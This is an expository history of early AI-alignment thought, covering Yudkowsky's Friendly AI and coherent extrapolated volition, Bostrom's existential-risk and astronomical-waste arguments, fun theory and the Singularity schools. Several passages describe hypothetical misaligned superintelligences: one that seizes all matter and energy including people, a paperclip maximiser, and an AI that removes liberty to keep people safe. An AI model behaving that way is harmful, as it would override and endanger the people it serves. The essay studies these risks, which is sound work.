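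The result depends on the AI's belief that its programmers are reliable, and a young AI gets that belief from the programmers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular. He thought the circularity did no harm if the programmers really were reliable, but it limited how much the AI could trust them. If the AI reads about human nature and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that they are deluded about everything, nothing they type can raise its confidence above 99.8%. Exaggeration doesn't help either, because if they claim 99% confidence in each of 100 statements and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 95%. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might discard nearly everything they have told it.

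Yudkowsky also saw that corrections would have less effect as the AI became more intelligent. A superintelligence that can already predict what its programmers would say learns almost nothing when they say it. If it is still going wrong because of a flaw in how its goals work, rather than in what the goals are, more corrections won't fix it. He therefore considered external reference semantics necessary but not sufficient for an AI about to improve itself very quickly.

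### Where the programmers got their values

The next part of the design was meant to let the AI keep working without its programmers. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic AI whose programmers give it several thousand separate instructions, each to get one vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. Then a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers. If the AI has formed any idea of why the instructions were so similar, it can guess what to do with the next vehicle.

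He called the sources of a person's values "shapers". They include principles, such as the moral equality of all people, and deeper habits of thought, such as expecting a reason before treating one person differently from another. An AI that learned the shapers could correct its programmers' mistakes. If a programmer judged something right by combining a sound principle with a factual error, the AI could keep the principle, fix the error and reach a different conclusion.

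In the part of the design Yudkowsky called "shaper/anchor semantics", an "anchor" marks a value whose reasons the programmers can't fully state. If they give a bad argument for a good prohibition and the AI sees that the argument fails, the anchor leads it to look for the missing reason before dropping the prohibition.

"Causal validity semantics" extended the same idea to the whole AI. The AI would see its code and goals as the result of a chain of causes beginning with its programmers' intentions, and would treat anything that interfered with that chain as a mistake. Someone who means to type "friendly" and gets "frqendly" corrects the typo. The AI would likewise correct a bug or a badly conceived goal system, rewriting itself as its programmers should have written it. If they later regretted giving it causal validity semantics, it should ideally be able to remove that too.

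This requires a way to tell valid causes from invalid ones. Yudkowsky started from the rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. If you trace causes back far enough, this rule leaves nothing valid, since it is hard to see what could have been a valid cause before life existed. He answered that a rule that eliminates everything also eliminates itself. The AI would use its values as a whole to judge each part of them, as human philosophers do. He admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part" and expected to correct or extend the theory.

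The AI's values would ultimately come from what humans have in common. Yudkowsky proposed adding together the desires of everyone on Earth. Selfish desires would roughly cancel out because each one favours a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other like the light waves in a laser. He thought two AIs taught by different people would probably end up identical.

That is doubtful, because a taste for revenge might be as widely shared as altruism, and love of one's own family gives people almost as many different goals as selfishness does. In June 2002 someone on the SL4 list asked what evidence cognitive science had that people share the characteristics that make up moral thinking. Yudkowsky cited an argument by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that complex adaptations are nearly always common to a whole species. This supports the idea that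 people share the mental machinery for moral thought, but the same machinery can produce very different moralities.

### The optimization process

Yudkowsky still thought of a Friendly AI as a kind of person. In May 2002 he told the SL4 list that an idealised human reasoning about morality was a much better analogy for it than an algorithm producing an output. He added that engineers building one could not rely on any analogy. Around that time, Emil Gilliam, who had read a draft of *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, pointed out that Yudkowsky's idea of an AI was very close to his idea of a human. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too hard for people to design.

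According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he gave up this picture because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved an imaginary physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen, and so forced whatever events led up to them. The effect wasn't a mind, and it hadn't evolved. He had previously contrasted human intelligence with natural selection, and this third example helped him see that all three were optimization processes, meaning that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

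An AI of this kind takes in information, uses a model of the world to predict the results of each available action, and chooses the action whose results rank highest on its utility function, which scores every outcome. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes o, where P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action and U(o) is its score. Greater intelligence gives the AI better probabilities and lets it think of more actions, but does not change U. With a different U, the same AI would pursue different outcomes just as skilfully.

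This is essentially the point Bostrom made in 1998 about a superintelligence that makes park benches, with a mechanism added. The builders can still choose a U that refers to something the AI has to discover, as external reference semantics does. But they have to build that reference in, because learning about ethics won't change U. The argument is clearest for a machine with a separate, fixed utility function, and weaker for a mind whose values change as it learns, as people's do, though those values needn't change for the better.

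Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design, insofar as it made sense at all, would have turned everything within its reach into "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He didn't spell out the steps, but they are easy to reconstruct. The AI's only task was to find a goal worth having. Computing power and energy would help with almost any goal it might find, so it would gather them first. If it never found a goal, it would keep gathering them, and would use the matter in people and the Earth to do so. In 1998 he had expected an AI to do nothing if its search for a goal went wrong.

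### Why benevolence is a small target

If a superintelligence can pursue any goal, most possible goals leave people out. A good future also depends on getting many things right at once. Suppose there are twenty of them, and builders who don't understand the problem have an even chance of getting each one right. Their chance of getting all twenty right is about one in a million. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that when he told other AI designers how small the target was, they asked how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

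A commenter on that essay objected that most arrangements of an airliner's parts don't fly either, which matters little to someone planning a flight. This is a good objection to the twenty coin tosses. Builders don't choose a utility function at random, so the number of bad ones doesn't tell us how likely they are to choose one. That likelihood depends on how well they can aim for a good one. The commenter also doubted that outcomes divide neatly into success and failure, and expected a range of possible futures, some better than others.

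The argument succeeds against Yudkowsky's old plan, because anyone who welcomes whatever superintelligence comes first isn't trying to choose its values. To show that careful builders would also fail, he also needed to claim that an AI with nearly the right values would be about as bad as one with the wrong ones. In 2008 he described the problem as a "sheer blank wall" that one either gets over or doesn't.

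### Checking the date

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates the realisation to late 2002, and messages from the time are consistent with this. He drew his analogy with an idealised human in May 2002, but he was clearly thinking differently by 10 May 2003, when he replied to Bill Hibbard's *SIAI critique* (2003). Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that the institute used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" in its design recommendations without defining them rigorously.

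Yudkowsky agreed, and called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He said a theory of Friendly AI would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations it knows how to perform. In 2001 he had relied on words like "normative", which a human reader can understand but not program.

He had also changed his mind about guidelines. In 2001 the institute recommended that companies whose AI might eventually surpass humans install each safety feature one step before they needed it. He now said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them from scratch.

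He later gave up other parts of the 2001 design as well:

- Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, replaced his account of what Friendliness is. He also remarked there that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate term than "artificial intelligence".
- In 2001 he thought that the right structure would let an AI tolerate "ludicrous amounts of programmer error". By the time of *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insights would build an AI whose values drifted as it improved itself and then froze forever. A Friendly AI would need a guarantee that its values would survive a billion changes to its own design.

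In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong discussion about ten years after CFAI came out, readers reported that Yudkowsky no longer thought it worth reading. One of them knew people at the institute who believed it made important points found nowhere else. But Yudkowsky kept the aim of moral improvement. He told Hibbard that people today might seem like barbarians by future standards, so a Friendly AI should have the human ability to grow morally, "not a morality frozen in time".

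Hibbard also objected on political grounds. He expected governments and companies to give their AIs values that served power and profit, and wanted the public to stop them through regulation. Yudkowsky thought anyone who fought over an AI's values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because nobody yet knew how to give an AI any values reliably. If people did learn how, he thought they could easily find a fair set of values, and he found it hard to believe that anyone with that skill would use it for something "so small and mean".

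This is a version of the belief he had just given up, that great intelligence would make an AI good. He still expected a deep understanding of AI to make its builders good. Bostrom's argument supports this idea no more than the earlier one.

### What happened to urgency, openness and the readiness to code

When Yudkowsky accepted that AI could be dangerous, he at first changed his plans very little. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he blames this on having changed his mind gradually. He never had to admit one large mistake, so he could keep adjusting his arguments to support the old strategy. He also felt, without quite saying so, that the Singularity could not fail as long as humanity survived to reach it.

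Of the three, Yudkowsky first gave up his readiness to write code. In 2001 he still intended to start as soon as the institute had enough money. He recalls that when he saw what his old design would have done, he knew he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." This was hard for him because AI researchers respected people who had code, or who at least said they needed only funding to write it. Goertzel replied in a comment that Yudkowsky was simply describing theoretical AI research, which many academics did. The institute took longer to change course and was still recruiting programmers in April 2003.

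Yudkowsky's sense of urgency lasted longer. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a commenter quoted back to him in 2008, he said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence if somebody would pay at least $100 million a year for it, but that nobody was offering and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". In May 2003, he warned that cheaper computing might let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it. He still saw a deadline, but now treated it as a reason to hurry with the theory. By 2008 he was advising researchers to ignore time pressure and their rivals completely, because otherwise they could not see what the problem required.

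Yudkowsky and the institute gave up openness in stages. The institute decided in September 2000 not to publish its code, but in *Creating Friendly AI* Yudkowsky still hoped that all AI projects would share what they learned about Friendliness, and he wanted to hire an "evangelist" to help other teams with it. He recalls that in 2001 he still associated secrecy with the bad guys. By 2008 he considered this a mistake, and compared it to an argument between the Manhattan Project physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi over whether to keep early results on nuclear chain reactions secret, as Szilard wanted. None of his messages from 2002 or 2003 shows when he changed his mind.

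Despite these changes, he still opposed regulation. In 2003 he told Hibbard that government officials could not tell whether an AI was safe by looking at its design. In 2008 he still thought he had been largely right about governments, but he was no longer confident that scientists or private companies would do any better.

### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He understood Yudkowsky's strategy as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg thought this was risky because a theorist with no concrete AI design to study would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so somebody else would build one first.

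Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was the problem of building an AI, with most of the possible designs ruled out because they were unstable, rather than a separate problem to solve before or after it. He wrote that "do the right thing" was not a module that somebody could add. The difficulty didn't depend on how much time anybody had, and a team that was better than all its rivals could still fail because it might not be good enough to solve the problem. A commenter named Vladimir added that there was no point in reaching an outcome faster without knowing that it would be good.

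Legg replied that his point still held, because Yudkowsky's small group was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods and so would probably have no effect on the future. Most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If one of these researchers was going to switch on such a machine anyway, Legg preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, since that was the one likely to matter.

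Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement between Legg and Yudkowsky. Suppose that careless builders have a 1% chance of a good outcome. A group that insists on a full solution has a 90% chance of a good outcome if it finishes first, but only a 1% chance of finishing first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 1.9%. If hurrying raises the group's chance of finishing first to 30% but lowers its chance of a good outcome in that case to 10%, the overall chance rises to 3.7%. But if hurried precautions are no better than none, the overall chance falls to 1%. Legg's strategy therefore depends on partial safety improving the odds. Yudkowsky's blank wall implies that it would barely improve them, but he had no proof of that.

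Another commenter suggested combining the two kinds of work, with one group supplying the theory of Friendliness and another the AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an arbitrary project that was about to destroy the world. He said the project would need to have worked with far more concern for safety from the start than any he could see. Legg was right that large companies would build the most capable systems. DeepMind was one of them, and none waited for a complete theory of Friendliness.

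## What a good Singularity was supposed to be

If programmers had to choose a superintelligence's goals, they needed some idea of what a good future contained. The Singularitarian Principles had offered the hope of endless growth for everyone. Many people found this unappealing because they expected an endless life to be boring. In a passage reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky complained that conservatives routinely treat boredom as a conclusive argument against longer lifespans. He also thought that people might lose the motivation to work for a future nobody could imagine wanting to live in.

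### Fun without end

In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky tried to show that at least one kind of fun never runs out. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Working out how to solve it is fun because it involves deep problems that break down into smaller ones, but using the same method on another scrambled cube is relaxing at best. A mind therefore needs new problems, and a more intelligent mind gets through them faster because it sees sooner when two problems are really the same. A person might find a four-dimensional Cube completely new, while a transhuman would feel that they had already solved it.

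Yudkowsky answered that greater intelligence also opens up new problems. Humans get bored with puzzles that could occupy apes for years, but they have far more interesting ones of their own. The number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions, since each extra binary digit doubles the number of descriptions. He admitted that he couldn't prove the number of problems a mind can understand grows in the same way, and his only evidence was the jump from apes to humans.

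Yudkowsky wanted people to enjoy making real discoveries, with feelings that followed each stage of the work, much as people enjoy the taste and texture of a meal and not just its calories. He rejected two routes to endless pleasure that might seem simpler. People who could edit their own minds could stimulate their pleasure centres directly, or switch off their sense of repetition and happily carve table legs for a thousand years.

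This was a judgement about what makes a life good, and someone who cares only about pleasure would not share it. Yudkowsky was willing to switch off boredom in some cases. He thought a mind that could watch its own lowest-level operations shouldn't be bored by them, just as the visual cortex doesn't get bored with processing images. He called some changes "philosophically acceptable" but gave no general rule for identifying them. He also conceded that a drive to solve puzzles is arbitrary from a broad enough view, and that his theory would probably be irrelevant if an objective morality existed.

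A safe world creates a different problem, because nobody in it can save a loved one's life. Yudkowsky suggested that people could still help each other in complicated social games, for example by helping a partner conquer a kingdom in the online game EverQuest. But the help would matter only if failing would make the partner unhappy. He considered keeping a limited amount of "managed unhappiness" for this purpose, or changing people's emotions so that giving someone a great benefit felt as satisfying as preventing a disaster, but he didn't settle on either.

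Yudkowsky later replaced this page with a sequence of posts, which he summarised in *31 Laws of Fun* in January 2009. He advised anyone imagining a utopia to think about a typical day after people have got used to it, rather than the moment they hear the good news. He wanted to replace drudgery with worthwhile challenges instead of abolishing work. He thought people should get stronger over time, steer their own lives and not have to compete with vastly superior minds. He also warned against offering people artificially perfect romantic partners, since other people are among the most complicated and interesting things in anyone's life.

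The sequence gave a better reason for rejecting endless pleasure. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* explains that a fulfilled life requires many things, including love, learning and challenge, and that it is a mistake to maximise just one. The laws also limit what a superintelligence should do for people. If it solved every problem, they would have nothing left to do, which is close to Max More's old worry that faith in rescue makes people passive. To avoid this, Yudkowsky proposed a world with good, stable rules that are the same for everyone, in which no powerful mind arranges individual lives.

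According to one of the laws, a good future should shock us at first. Yudkowsky wrote that parts of the modern world would horrify Benjamin Franklin because the world has improved. A commenter asked how anyone could know it had improved, since Franklin's moral thinking might have been better than ours. Answering that question requires a way to tell moral progress from mere change.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

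Yudkowsky had proposed one in 2004. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out what humanity would want under better conditions for deciding, and act on that. Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is really in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition by predicting what they would want if they:

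- knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is;
- thought faster, so that they found solutions that would otherwise take them another week of thought;
- were more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition leaves Steve alive;
- had grown up farther together, since people develop by dealing with each other and not in isolation.

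The AI would also keep track of how reliable its extrapolations were. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases where the AI can't predict what someone would want, "muddle" for cases where the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Wishes are coherent when many people strongly agree, the AI can predict this with confidence, and few others strongly disagree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there's an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everybody's life with them.

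He gave no formula, but an invented example shows how the rules might work. Suppose humanity consists of 100 people, and 45 want the AI to end ageing but 55 don't.

1. Forty of the opponents imagine centuries of frailty. If they knew that they would stay healthy, they would change their minds, so there are now 85 supporters and 15 opponents.
2. Five of the remaining opponents only want to outlive a rival, and they wish they were less spiteful. Without that desire they would have no view.
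3. The last ten still believe, however much they learn and think, that a human life ought to end.

If these ten object only to living forever themselves, the AI can offer the treatment and force it on nobody. But if they object to anyone having it, one side must lose. Suppose each wish gets a weight from 0 to 1 for its strength and clarity, and the ten opponents' wishes each get 1. If the 85 supporters' wishes average 0.8, they outweigh the opponents' by 68 to 10 and the AI ends ageing. If the supporters' wishes are muddled, because many of them would later regret such long lives, the average might be only 0.1. The opponents then win by 10 to 8.5, and the AI does nothing. So the result can depend on the weights, which the programmers would have to choose, at least at first.

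Two days after he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky decided that these rules might be too rigid as a starting point. If people had to compromise on every change, they could hardly ever remove the rule that required compromise. He therefore wanted to let people rewrite the whole process if they agreed strongly enough. He thought of CEV as an "initial dynamic" for asking humanity what it wanted instead. The answer might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

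### Why not just write down good principles?

Yudkowsky kept hearing suggestions for moral principles that programmers could give an AI, and he complained that nobody asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. He thought human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that if programmers managed to copy ten of them into an AI, it would ignore the rest and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

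Morals also change. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of what Americans accepted in 2000, including some things most people now regard as clear improvements. Yudkowsky thought we might shock future people just as much, perhaps by keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school. An AI that permanently enforced the morals of 1800 would have prevented the changes that followed. An AI that predicted what people would later regret could act on those regrets now.

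To keep his own values from deciding the outcome, he imagined that al-Qaeda terrorists were building the AI and were cautious enough to fear making a mistake. Neither side could persuade the other to adopt its morals. But he thought each might advise the other not to trust its present self, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. He decided to follow the advice he would give them.

This makes CEV much more open to change than a list of principles, but the generation alive at the start still has a special role. The AI begins with what those people think it means to be wiser or better, and it can't judge their starting point by a standard that none of them would come to accept. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final results, each best by its own criteria. He was content with that as long as the result was a good place to live.

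### Whose wishes, whether they agree, and who may start it

CEV takes account of all living humans. Animals and future people count only if living humans would want them to, and Yudkowsky was willing to let the extrapolated majority decide whether chimpanzees should get a vote in the next round. Christian Rovner, a correspondent, worried about what else a majority could decide. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent minds.

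Rovner wanted the design to protect minorities from coercion. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could learn about inalienable rights only from people who believed in them, and that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would be taking over the world. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also refused to give each person control of a separate future, because people could go from a collective system to an individual one but not back, and because a six-month-old baby's own wishes might not include growing into an adult.

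Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. After a rejection, they could try another definition of what humanity wants, up to about three times. These restrictions would limit how much the programmers could steer the result, but the judge would find the decision very difficult. Yudkowsky was sure that even a wonderful future would contain things that horrify people today, so the judge couldn't tell from being horrified whether the process had failed.

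Another objection was that people's wishes might never agree. Yudkowsky repeated his 2001 argument that altruistic wishes add up while opposing ones cancel out, but he now also explained how extrapolation might reduce disagreement, since some disputes come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. That still leaves people like the ten in the invented case. Yudkowsky said that if humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the AI should shut down without forcing an answer. Shutting down would be safe in itself, but the developers of the next AI might be willing to force one.

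Hanson objected on political grounds in a 2008 comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*. He said that a wish to give everyone what a certain process chooses is still one person's wish, and that many people would see an attempt to put such an AI in charge as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all. He hoped that the AI would set up better rules, fade into the background and eventually disappear, although he thought he had no right to program this in.

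The pie is a good answer to the charge that CEV would serve its makers, but Hanson was also asking who had agreed to let them start it. People can accept that a division is fair and still object to a private group making it for the whole world, especially if nobody can reverse it. Yudkowsky thought programmers must never steer a CEV once it was running but could decide to run one, so he still held the old Singularitarian belief that a small group could act for everyone.

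He later stopped recommending CEV for the first powerful AI. In an entry for Arbital, a reference site he helped create in the 2010s, he called it a possible goal for a project's second AI and suggested that the first should carry out limited tasks. By the time of *AGI Ruin* (2022), he considered CEV far too complicated for a first attempt. An AI with a limited task doesn't need to understand everything people value, as long as it avoids serious side effects and lets its operators switch it off. But such an AI does what its operators tell it to, so the choice of operators matters even more.

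### Bostrom and the cost of failure

While Yudkowsky was asking what an AI should aim for, Bostrom was studying how the future might go wrong. He told readers of Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that his work on the subject had grown out of a talk at one of the institute's gatherings. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He described four kinds of disaster:

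- In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. For example, people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating machine.
- In a "crunch", humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, perhaps because a world government stops technological progress.
- In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a small part of what was possible and desirable. One uploaded person might take over and exclude everyone else.
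- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total existential risk below 25%. His definition of existential risk kept much of the Singularitarian hope, because it counted remaining human forever as a catastrophe, even if nobody died early. He called this outcome a "crunch". Someone who doesn't think humanity's potential lies in becoming posthuman would have no reason to call every crunch a disaster.

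In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) returned to his example of a superintelligence with a pointless goal, which now made paperclips instead of park benches. In 1998 he had found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one, but now he wrote that a well-meaning team might do so by making a big mistake. He wanted a superintelligence's top goal to be philanthropic and to cover at least all humans. He argued that if the benefits were vast enough, giving everyone a share would matter more than how the benefits were divided, since even a tiny share could be enough for a very long and very good life.

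Bostrom also suggested asking a superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time with better memory and intelligence. This was close to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky published a year later. Bostrom presented his suggestion as a way to avoid defining every goal in detail, but he didn't explain how to combine the answers of people who disagreed.

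He still concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He gave the old reason that if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both. But the conclusion doesn't follow if waiting makes superintelligence safer. Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if people build it now, and waiting lowers this to 20% but exposes them to a 10% risk from nanotechnology in the meantime. The total risk of waiting is 10% plus 20% of the remaining 90%, which is 28%, so waiting is slightly better.

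### *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many possible lives would be lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars, that a computer built around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that running a human mind takes about 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds at a time. If each lived for a century, every century of delay would mean the loss of 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 a second. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss would be about 10^14 lives a second.

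Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though they seem to be an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

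Suppose a settled universe would last T years and be equally valuable in each, and humanity has a probability p of settling it. If waiting t years raises p by d, waiting is better when (p + d)(T − t) is greater than pT. For short delays, this means d/p must be greater than about t/T. If T is a billion years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises p by more than a billionth of its value. For people already alive, the earlier comparison with 55 million deaths a year gave a threshold of about 0.9%, which is some nine million times higher.

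The argument therefore reverses "sooner is better" for a total utilitarian, who tries to maximise the sum of wellbeing and counts the absence of a possible happy life as a loss. It does not do so for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, because they would all die long before a ten-million-year delay ended. Bostrom accepted that such a person should balance safety against speed. He had already raised the problem in *Existential Risks*, noting that even a smooth transition in eighty years would be a disaster if a good future had to include most people now living. He left the question open there and returned to it in a later paper on timing.

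*Astronomical Waste* shows only how much safety is worth, so a total utilitarian still needs evidence that a particular delay would make the future safer. Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay, but his argument has changed how people use it. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically mean the loss from extinction or a badly flawed future.

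### A solved world

Bostrom also avoided assuming that better technology makes life better, which is why he preferred "technological development" to "progress" in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectured that if research continues, people will eventually gain every important ability that technology can provide. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asked what people would do all day if this had happened and they had also avoided disaster and learned to govern themselves well.

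They would have no need to work, and many of their hobbies would lose their point too. People could get the benefits of exercise from a pill, and machines might be better than parents at bringing up children. They could also change their own minds at will. Yudkowsky had discussed people with this power in 2002, using Bostrom's word "autopotent". Bostrom offered five things that could still make such lives good:

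- pleasure;
- rich and varied experiences, for example of beauty or understanding;
- activities that people do for their own sake;
- purposes that people create for themselves, as players do when they accept the rules of a game;
- purposes that come from other people and from traditions, such as keeping a promise to someone who wants you in particular to do something.

Yudkowsky had based his first theory on an endless supply of new problems, and had treated pleasure without achievement as a failure. Bostrom put pleasure first and thought it would be worth a great deal by itself. People who can choose their own feelings need not be bored, even when they have nothing new to discover. But Bostrom thought a life of pleasure alone might leave out other things of value, so he added the rest of the list.

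In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that people who worry about the long-term future have paid too little attention to how good it will be if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but a surviving civilisation would on average achieve only 10% of the best possible value. Raising the chance of survival to 100% would then add 2% of that value, while making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would add 72%, 36 times as much. The comparison depends heavily on the 10%. MacAskill expects such a low figure mainly because a rich and peaceful civilisation could still lose most of its value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds.

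## How the movement divided, 2005 to 2013

While Yudkowsky and Bostrom were working out what a superintelligence should aim for, many people learned the word "Singularity" from Ray Kurzweil, a successful inventor who meant something different by it. His book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. By early 2013 the word had so many meanings that the Singularity Institute had sold the brand and changed its name.

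### Kurzweil's Singularity

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book, Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He defines a singularitarian as anyone who understands this and has thought about what it means for their own life. Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, this one doesn't require wanting the Singularity or working towards it.

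Kurzweil argued from trends. He thought people expect the next fifty years to bring roughly as much change as the last fifty because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. For example, a pond less than 1% covered in lily pads can be only seven doublings from full if the pads keep doubling. By his estimate, the rate of progress doubles every decade. At the rate of the year 2000, the twentieth century's progress would have taken about twenty years, and the twenty-first century's would take about 20,000.

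Kurzweil seems to have counted each decade at the rate it ends with, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 14,800. Either way, the new century brings about a thousand times as much progress as the old one, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. The bigger problem is that there is no agreed unit of progress. Engineers can measure how much computing a dollar buys, but they can't use that trend to predict when a particular medicine will arrive. In 2005 Kurzweil expected drugs that let people eat as much as they want without gaining weight within five to ten years, and none arrived in that time.

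He also wrote that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend first becomes noticeable and then rises very quickly. But an exponential curve has no knee, since the apparent bend moves to a later date if you redraw the graph over a longer period.

Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. Electronic circuits are several million times faster than the basic operations of the brain, and he thought people would use them to extend their minds until there was no distinction between human and machine. He divided the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally a universe filled with intelligence. In his scheme the Singularity begins with the merger, and LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* says he dated it to 2045.

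In this picture, people become the superintelligences, so there is little need to solve the problem that had come to occupy Yudkowsky, which was how to choose goals for a separate one. But that works only if people can keep up. A machine that doesn't depend on a human brain might improve faster than one that does, and somebody would then have to choose its goals.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky had complained about the drift in the meaning of "Singularity" before Kurzweil's book appeared. In a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, he wrote that people had confused Vinge's idea with any graph that went to infinity, including one of world population that did so in 2029. He insisted that the word meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of our predictions.

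By September 2007 he had decided that these were two separate ideas. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) divided the discussion as follows, giving each school a modest core claim and a bolder strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
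| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots up to physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support each other. Technology could be speeding up and could soon produce minds smarter than ours, which could then speed it up further. The strong claims conflict:

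- Accelerating change against the intelligence explosion: if AI researchers think at the speed of transistors, progress will outrun the old curves. Nobody can then use Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the world of 2099.
- Accelerating change against the event horizon: anyone who predicts 2099 is claiming to know what minds much smarter than their own will do.
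- The intelligence explosion against the event horizon: a rapid rise to superintelligence is itself a prediction about what smarter minds will do.

Yudkowsky explained only the first two conflicts, but the third matters most for his work. As Bostrom had argued in 1998, people who think the future is unpredictable have no reason to try to steer it, so Yudkowsky could not work on Friendly AI and still believe the strong form of the event horizon claim.

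The schools' ideas were easily mixed. Kurzweil, for example, opened his book's section on smooth exponential trends with a quotation from Michael Anissimov, the Singularity Institute's advocacy director, who expected a self-improving AI to cause a fundamental discontinuity. Yudkowsky found such mixtures annoying. He was more annoyed by people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article and concluded that some nerds were expecting an unspecified huge event. He called this fourth meaning of "Singularity" "apocalyptism".

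Vinge's position was milder than the strong claim associated with his name. In a September 2005 talk, Vinge (2005) said only that what lies beyond the Singularity is less predictable than what came before. He didn't think the Singularity was certain, but called it "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon". He saw two main alternatives. One was a disaster, since humans are dangerous to each other and all live in one small place. The other, which he had also raised in 1998, was that software would fail to keep up with hardware. He suggested a gloomy law under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold improvement in computers would add the same amount to what programs could do.

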